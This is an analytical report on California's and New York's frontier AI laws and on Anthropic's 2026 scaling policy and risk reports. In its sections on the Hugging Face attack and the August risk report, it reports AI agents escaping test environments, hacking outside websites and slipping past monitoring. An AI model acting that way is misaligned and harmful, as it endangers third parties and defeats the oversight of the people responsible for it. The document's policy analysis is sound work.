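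Earlier drafts of SB 1047 contained something close to a capability threshold. They exempted a developer from most of the duties if it could reasonably exclude, with a margin for safety, the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Developers would have examined models above the compute threshold and written full protocols only for those they could not clear, which is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. By August the exemption was gone. A developer relying on it would have had to prove the absence of hazardous capabilities, usually before training the model, whereas the final text let it write a short protocol for a harmless model. The change made the trigger easier to apply and made the law rely more on the compute threshold.

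Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and criticised its threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. A California State Assembly analysis of the later bill quotes his objection to any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Newsom convened a group of experts to provide that analysis, and the group reported in June 2025.

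### SB 53 and the missing outer standard

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed that report and has been in force since January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations despite Newsom's doubts about size as a guide to danger, but it dropped the training-cost threshold and added one for company revenue. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, including publishing a frontier AI framework.

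| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in company revenue |
| Developer's document | Protocol with requirements objective enough for a third party to check | Framework that describes the developer's approach to ten topics |
| Test of adequacy | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | None |
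| Outside check | Yearly independent audit | Developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine for a safety breach | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Who can move the compute line | A state agency, every year | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |

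The ten topics include the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its security for unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer can meet the requirement with a series of capability tiers. It must then follow what it has published.

A developer could publish a framework with one very high capability threshold and promise only that its executives would consider mitigations if a model reached it. That framework would describe the developer's approach to thresholds and mitigations. If the developer covered the other topics just as minimally and kept its few promises, the Attorney General would have trouble finding a violation. Under SB 1047, the same document would have exposed the developer to a lawsuit.

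Some constraints remain. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its compliance with its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, so a framework that ignores them will look bad in public. The definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) determines what the framework must address, but not how much of that risk is acceptable. The nearest thing to a general standard is a statement in the legislature's opening findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", which no section of the law requires them to do.

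A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days after a material change. It can change an inconvenient requirement shortly before a release, as Anthropic did with its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4.

The law also gives developers a reason to write less and to keep their promises vague. The Attorney General could fine them for breaking a precise promise, so a vague one is much safer. SB 1047 would have counteracted this by demanding objective and detailed requirements, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

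There is still a reasonable case for this design. Before 2026, no legal penalty applied specifically to a company that ignored its own framework, and now one does. The state does not need to hire experts to judge whether safeguards are adequate, which it probably could not have done in time. Companies had already written their frameworks when the law took effect, so they could not weaken them without someone noticing. But the law's effect depends on the quality of these frameworks, which the state did not write and cannot reject.

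New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, required a safety and security protocol and barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in March 2026 they replaced the protocol duty with SB 53's framework duty, effective January 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and set up an office to oversee developers, but like California, it has dropped the ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk. Illinois has since enacted its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust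 but Verify*, argue that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 have consequences well beyond the state.

### The first dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, but could not rule it out. As a precaution, it treated the model as High, the first time it had done so for cybersecurity.

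Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law. As the group read the framework, a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against both misuse and misalignment, in which the model itself deceives its developer, sabotages work or hides what it can do. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, and was confident that it had complied with the law. It had also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute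 tests.

The dispute is about the meaning of a few sentences that OpenAI wrote in April 2025, when no law required it to follow them. A court would have to decide whether the sentences about High cyber models contain an unstated condition about autonomy. If they don't, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If they do, the court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's substitute tests were enough to show that the condition was not met, and the framework gives little guidance on that.

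It is also unclear which side a real ambiguity should favour. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they tend to read laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused, and SB 53 turns the developer's text into something like a penal law. SB 53 makes good faith a defence for misleading statements but does not list it as a defence for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincerity about what it meant might not settle the matter.

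OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can write an exploit but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to cause trouble on its own initiative. But if this was what OpenAI meant, it had almost ten months to say so before the release, and it offered the clarification only when it had a model that needed one. Anthropic had interpreted the phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" in much the same circumstances, with a product waiting. Interpreting a policy this late is awkward when the policy is voluntary, but under SB 53 the interpretation determines whether the company has broken the law.

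Whether OpenAI committed a violation does not depend on whether the missing safeguards made GPT-5.3-Codex dangerous. Under SB 1047, by contrast, an ambiguous requirement might itself have breached the duty to write requirements that a third party could readily check. A court could also have set the wording aside and asked whether releasing the model without those safeguards showed reasonable care.

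By treating the model as High without proof, OpenAI also exposed itself to an accusation it could have avoided by concluding that the model fell just short. Activating safeguards as a precaution is among the most useful habits a developer can have, and a law that holds developers to their own frameworks may make it slightly riskier for them. A framework could address this by listing exactly which safeguards apply when the developer is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold.

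As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegation, the first raised under the law. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when the complaint became public.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

The July attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for SB 53, because OpenAI's agents had clearly done something dangerous. State officials still concluded that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for an incident report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

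Under SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", three of which require that someone has already died or suffered serious harm, or that there has been catastrophic damage. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It can be argued that agents that secretly escaped their test environment fit this description, but only through several contestable steps. The law mentions attacks on other companies only if they cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

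SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting without a user's request. The attack would probably have qualified if the models exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original.

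According to the same Mission Local article, SB 53 also failed to cover break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, and an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Much of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from outside researchers, who could investigate only because OpenAI chose to give them access. An SB 1047 auditor would have had a right to see the records.

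In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted to define such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, but it would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research or copied its weights to a rented server. A legislature that adopted it would be making the usual mistake of a fixed list, which is to prepare only for the kind of accident that has already happened.

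On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance, under which a court can stop conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53.

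Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has refused to give details of all the incidents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

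The remedies probably influenced the choice of laws. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI, and does not mention court orders to change how a company works. The older laws allow such orders. They also let the state argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, whatever its framework said. In a nuisance case, a judge weighs whether the defendant's conduct unreasonably interferes with the public's safety, a test close to SB 1047's "unreasonable risk". Despite California's veto of SB 1047, a judge will therefore still apply an open-ended standard, but after the fact, under a law written without AI in mind, and without a protocol or an audit report to start from.

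Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That part of the case would be weaker if OpenAI had promised less, but the nuisance claim would survive because it depends on what OpenAI did.

### How many models the compute trigger covers

All of these duties depend on a model being trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed the recent growth in model capabilities more to better training methods than to larger training runs, and said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

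Kaplan's count may not match the law's exactly. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a base model and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model falls outside the law. If the company then trains the same model for another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and releases it as an update, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the update is a frontier model even though it may be only slightly better. The law does not mention the computing used to train a larger model whose answers are then used to train a smaller one. A company could therefore keep the large model for internal use and release a small one that has many of its capabilities.

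A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold. If Kaplan's figures hold under the law's method of counting, "most" suggests that at least one Claude model is above it. Anthropic's revenue is also far more than $500 million, so the company still has to publish a framework and follow it. But nearly all the specific duties apply only to the models above the threshold.

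| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|
| Have a framework and follow it | The framework need not cover the model |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Make no misleading statement about compliance with the framework | Yes, if the statement concerns the framework |
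| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for any general-purpose model |

If a company's framework covers all its models, as many do, California could perhaps fine the company for violating the framework with a smaller model. That would depend on how a court read the duty to comply with a framework "that applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". A company that trained nothing above the line would have no "frontier models" under the law, and so no obligations, however capable its models were.

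The legislature wrote in its findings that small companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day build dangerous models, and that this could require another law. It does not seem to have expected leading companies to build their best models below the law's threshold.

Outsiders have trouble telling which models are covered. A Brookings explainer puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs and states that no current model meets it. Kaplan's statement suggests that some models exceed the threshold and most do not. Other people had made the opposite mistake and overestimated Claude's training compute. A compute trigger is simple for engineers who have the logs, but for outsiders it can be as opaque as a capability test and harder to check, because they can at least try out a released model.

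The earlier formula for a single trigger, using invented numbers, left 4.8 of 20 dangerous models badly protected when the trigger covered 95% of them. At 40% coverage, the total would be 13.6. The formula exaggerates the practical difference because it counts every model outside the law as unprotected. Anthropic applies its own policy to models of any size and has announced no plan to stop. But for models outside the law, that policy may again be largely voluntary, which SB 53 was supposed to change.

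Lowering the threshold tenfold, to the figure in the EU's AI Act, would help temporarily. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take less than 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years and three months, so models with that ability could again fall below the threshold. The lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, though the revenue test would spare small companies the heaviest duties.

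By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered and whether a developer can know in advance that it will be. Only the legislature can change the law. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the compute figure every year by regulation, which is quicker than legislation.

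Even that might not have been enough, because the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, while training with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $42 million. At those prices, the agency could not have covered the smaller model by lowering the compute threshold. If the rent fell below about $1.44 an hour, the larger model would have fallen below the cost test too.

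Lawmakers could instead regulate the company rather than count operations for each model. A developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, or has trained one model above the compute threshold, could have duties for every model that matches its best ones in ability. SB 53 already uses this approach to decide who must write a framework and, more or less, for whistleblowers. Extending it to the other duties would cover efficient models from large companies. It would still not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and it would again require someone to judge capability, although "as good as our best model" is much easier to assess than "able to help a novice make a weapon".

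### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

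In July 2024 Anthropic asked California not to enforce safety measures before any harm occurred. Two years later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a government to be able to stop a training run in advance. On this point his plan goes further than SB 1047, under which a developer with a bad protocol could have gone ahead until someone sued. It would also let an outsider review the evidence and refuse permission, a power that SB 53 most clearly lacks.

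The plan would still rely mostly on an open risk argument. Apart from the waiting period, a fixed rule that anyone could check, the safeguards would depend on what assessors found and how officials interpreted it. The plan would work only if the government could hire people able to judge a training run before it happened. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of calling Astra's predecessor its most aligned model to date, which suggests that such judgments are hard even for the people who build the models.

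Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry getting rules that serve its own interests at the public's expense. The charge is plausible on its face. Anthropic can afford evaluators, assessments and waiting periods, but a new competitor might not be able to. A waiting period also matters less to a company that is already ahead, because its rivals have to wait too. And the government would probably recruit many of its experts from the companies they would supervise.

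However, the plan would burden frontier companies most, since they would be the first to have a training run blocked. A revenue or spending test could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its framework requirement. The strength of the objection would depend partly on who writes the tests, whether evaluators may work for a lab soon after inspecting it, and whether a company can challenge a decision that favours its rival. But it is a weak argument for keeping the current law, because under SB 53 each large developer writes its own safety rules, can amend them at will, and cannot lose a case for having set them too low.

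## Anthropic's 2026 move from fixed safeguards to risk reports

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic stopped trying to list in advance the safeguards that future models would need. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has capability thresholds, but next to each one Anthropic now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic makes its own argument in risk reports that it publishes every three to six months.

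In the same document, Anthropic withdrew a promise. It had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Since February, Anthropic has promised to delay only in a few circumstances that depend on its competitors. A company could make either of these changes without the other, and the reasons for them differ.

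### One row of the new table

Anthropic's table covers four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each danger, it gives a threshold, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans and recommendations differ widely for novel weapons.

In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic places a model over the threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

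If a model reaches this point, Anthropic plans to apply its ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones, to a wider range of dangerous uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that attackers, even well-funded and well-staffed groups, won't become significantly more likely to cause this kind of harm by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to protect against leading state-sponsored groups.

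The ASL-3 security standard, by contrast, did not cover the employees best placed to steal the weights or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full and still fall well short of its recommendation. It says it expects to meet the recommendation continuously for known weapons, but makes no such statement about novel ones.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic might have had to withdraw a model if it could not close such a gap. It now has to report the gap and explain why the model's benefits justify the risk.

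So far the gap is hypothetical. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold in May. The February version covered any significant help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but only with weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new version requires less severe harm but covers only help that replaces scarce experts. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

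### Anthropic's case against lists

Anthropic's complaint that lists are "overly rigid" only partly fits its experience. The lists it wrote in September 2023 were rigid, and it replaced them with broader requirements a year later. But the complaint can't apply to ASL-4, because Anthropic never wrote a list for it. ASL-3 seems to have worked. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic says that the old policy led it to build better classifiers and that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible at reasonable cost.

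A better reason is that nobody knew what ASL-4 should contain. That supports waiting to write the list, and Anthropic does hope its recommendations will become more specific over time.

Anthropic also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. It cites the inconclusive biology evidence as an example. Laboratory trials are so slow that developers have more powerful models by the time results arrive. But Anthropic could already use precautionary activation to deal with such doubts.

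Anthropic was mainly disappointed that its precaution persuaded nobody else. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to press other companies and governments to act, but being unable to rule out a danger makes a weak case. This is a fair criticism of thresholds as a means of persuasion, though the biology threshold had worked tolerably well as a rule for Anthropic's own conduct. The rewrite also did not remove the ambiguity, since Anthropic still has to decide whether its models have crossed the thresholds in the new table.

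Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cites RAND's view that SL5 is not yet possible, but this gives limited support because Anthropic's recommendations for novel weapons and automated research call for roughly SL4. SL4 may also be out of reach for a company that wants its researchers to stay productive, but Anthropic would need to argue that separately.

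Anthropic could have kept the fixed tiers and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It deserves some credit for deciding that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and for saying openly that it might not be able to meet the higher standards alone.

### The promise to stop

Even if Anthropic is right about fixed lists of safeguards, it could have kept its promise to stop and changed only the test for when to do so. It would then stop unless it could make a strong argument that the risk was acceptable, which is roughly how safety cases are supposed to work.

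Anthropic dropped the promise because of competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and responsible developers will lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument has some force, particularly against a long pause, but every leading company can use it, and a company that expects its rivals to do so has even less reason to pause.

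In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want to slow development, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

Anthropic kept some narrower promises, which concern what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those over the automated-research threshold:

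- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

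Both promises require good evidence about all of Anthropic's competitors, which the company admits it will often lack. Neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which the old promise would have mattered most.

In April Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy did not clearly require this pause. An actual pause is worth more than a promise that a company never has to keep, but Anthropic can end this one whenever it likes.

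### What goes into a risk report

For each danger, Anthropic's staff describe how a model could cause harm, what the tests show, and how well the safeguards work. They assess the remaining risk and state whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the matching recommendation for the industry. They must then explain why the benefits justify the risk.

Each risk report must also cover any important safeguards that changed or lapsed since the previous report, models that Anthropic began using internally in that time, and missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects.

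The safeguards described in a risk report become a weak kind of commitment, because Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures. In a sense, there is still a list of safeguards, but Anthropic writes it when they already exist or soon will, and a departure requires an explanation, not a halt.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, as they approved the ASL-3 decisions, and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. These extra requirements are a good check, because a company in a race can always make that argument.

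Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Anthropic could therefore redact most of a chapter on biological weapons without triggering a review, as long as none of its models had crossed the automated-research threshold. Since April, the Trust has been able to request a review even when none is required, and has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

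Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They publish their opinion of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must not reveal confidential details, such as a model's size or architecture, but are otherwise free to criticise Anthropic.

The reviewers may not receive the report until a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. By then the executives have already approved it. The reviewers can point out a flaw, but publicity is their only means of making Anthropic fix it.

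### One threshold, three wordings

So the compulsory review and the promises to delay depend on whether Anthropic has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic crosses it if models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, a term Anthropic has redefined twice.

| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration | What the new wording rules out |
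|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | |
| 3.1, April | Progress in AI capabilities as a whole doubles | Researchers merely become twice as productive |
| 3.4, July | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling over both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Progress stays steady but would have slowed without AI |

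A doubled rate means two years' progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In general, if the usual yearly gain is *g* and progress runs at *k* times that rate, the yearly gain is *g*<sup>*k*</sup>.

An invented example illustrates the July change. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and would now fall to threefold without AI's help, because other improvements are running out. With AI's help, it stays at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but Anthropic has not crossed the threshold.

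Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of AI progress that feeds on itself, and a steady rate might stay steady. This makes sense, and Anthropic described the April change as a clarification after readers pointed out the ambiguity. But both times it chose the interpretation that made the threshold take longer to reach, while its models were getting closer. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to be cautious if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. He would prefer them to honour the threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a product will find reasons why it shouldn't.

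### The February report

Anthropic published its first risk report with version 3.0. It then gave the section on automated research and some non-public material to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, for review, although review was not yet compulsory.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

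METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had reported the model automating a key field since its release. Without its own evidence, METR could not have known that Anthropic's conclusion was correct despite the bad argument for it. METR had no power to require changes, but its review led Anthropic to plan a revision of the public report.

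### The August report

The second report ran to 186 pages and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. These included "Model 2", which Anthropic intended only for its own use and which was somewhat more capable than the released Claude Mythos 5. Under a rule that applies only at release, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) looks much like a safety case. The section on misalignment divides the argument into eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, so a critic can say exactly where the argument fails. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

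Mowshowitz examines Anthropic's risk argument at length. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour, but the company had missed 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended access to the internet. In three of them, the model hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered the cases only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates the two ratings.

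The biology section gives figures that an outsider can dispute. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to make an unprecedented weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that a successful group's weapon would then be used, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. For ten such groups, it is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the totals he quotes. Mowshowitz thinks the 5–20% estimate is far too low, especially for accidents, and that using the top of a range gives little protection if the range itself is wrong.

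Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers exchanged 133 million messages with it over about 11 months while the biological weapons classifiers were off. Anthropic's systems had marked this traffic as internal use, so the classifiers did not screen it. As a result, Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report, and it worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

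This incident supports both designs. An inspector with a checklist and access to the systems could have found the gap by checking whether the classifiers were running on all outside traffic. Even a sophisticated argument about how hard the classifiers are to jailbreak would not have revealed it. But the public learned of the gap because Anthropic now has to report lapses. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote that he had been wrong, since Anthropic had disclosed so many failures it could have kept to itself.

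Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for automated research. One piece of evidence was CoBench, a test in which a model has to diagnose the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%.

The evidence on acceleration was closer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

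METR read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 2 means an 81-fold gain. Only the second reaches the threshold, though hardly anyone would treat the two situations differently.

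METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic regards the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it does not mean that a catastrophe is close. The danger Anthropic fears most is a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. Still, an early warning is of little use to readers who are told only that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

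### November: the threshold and the missing evidence

METR published a broader study on the same day. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

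The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. In the ninefold example, 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain in a year and 2.9 would mean a nearly 600-fold gain. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

Readers can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, as given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help any company that wanted to do the same. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's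 judgement on this threshold much as it previously had to trust Anthropic's. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic had even more control over a lighter review that METR published in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

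Some people thought METR's study had settled the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company already appeared to have crossed the threshold. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic agreed within days, but on different grounds. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It did not base this on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not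 meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's future. Anthropic counted expected progress instead of waiting for proof that might have come too late, the same kind of caution it showed with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

The threshold had much smaller consequences this time. The 2025 policy would have required at least ASL-4 security. The current policy attaches four main projects to the threshold, and Anthropic had finished at least one of them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it had compared with its bug bounties. Another project was to log and analyse all critical AI development inside the company. In August, Anthropic's monitoring still did not cover all employees or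 all work on its most sensitive computing clusters.

### Has the compulsory review happened?

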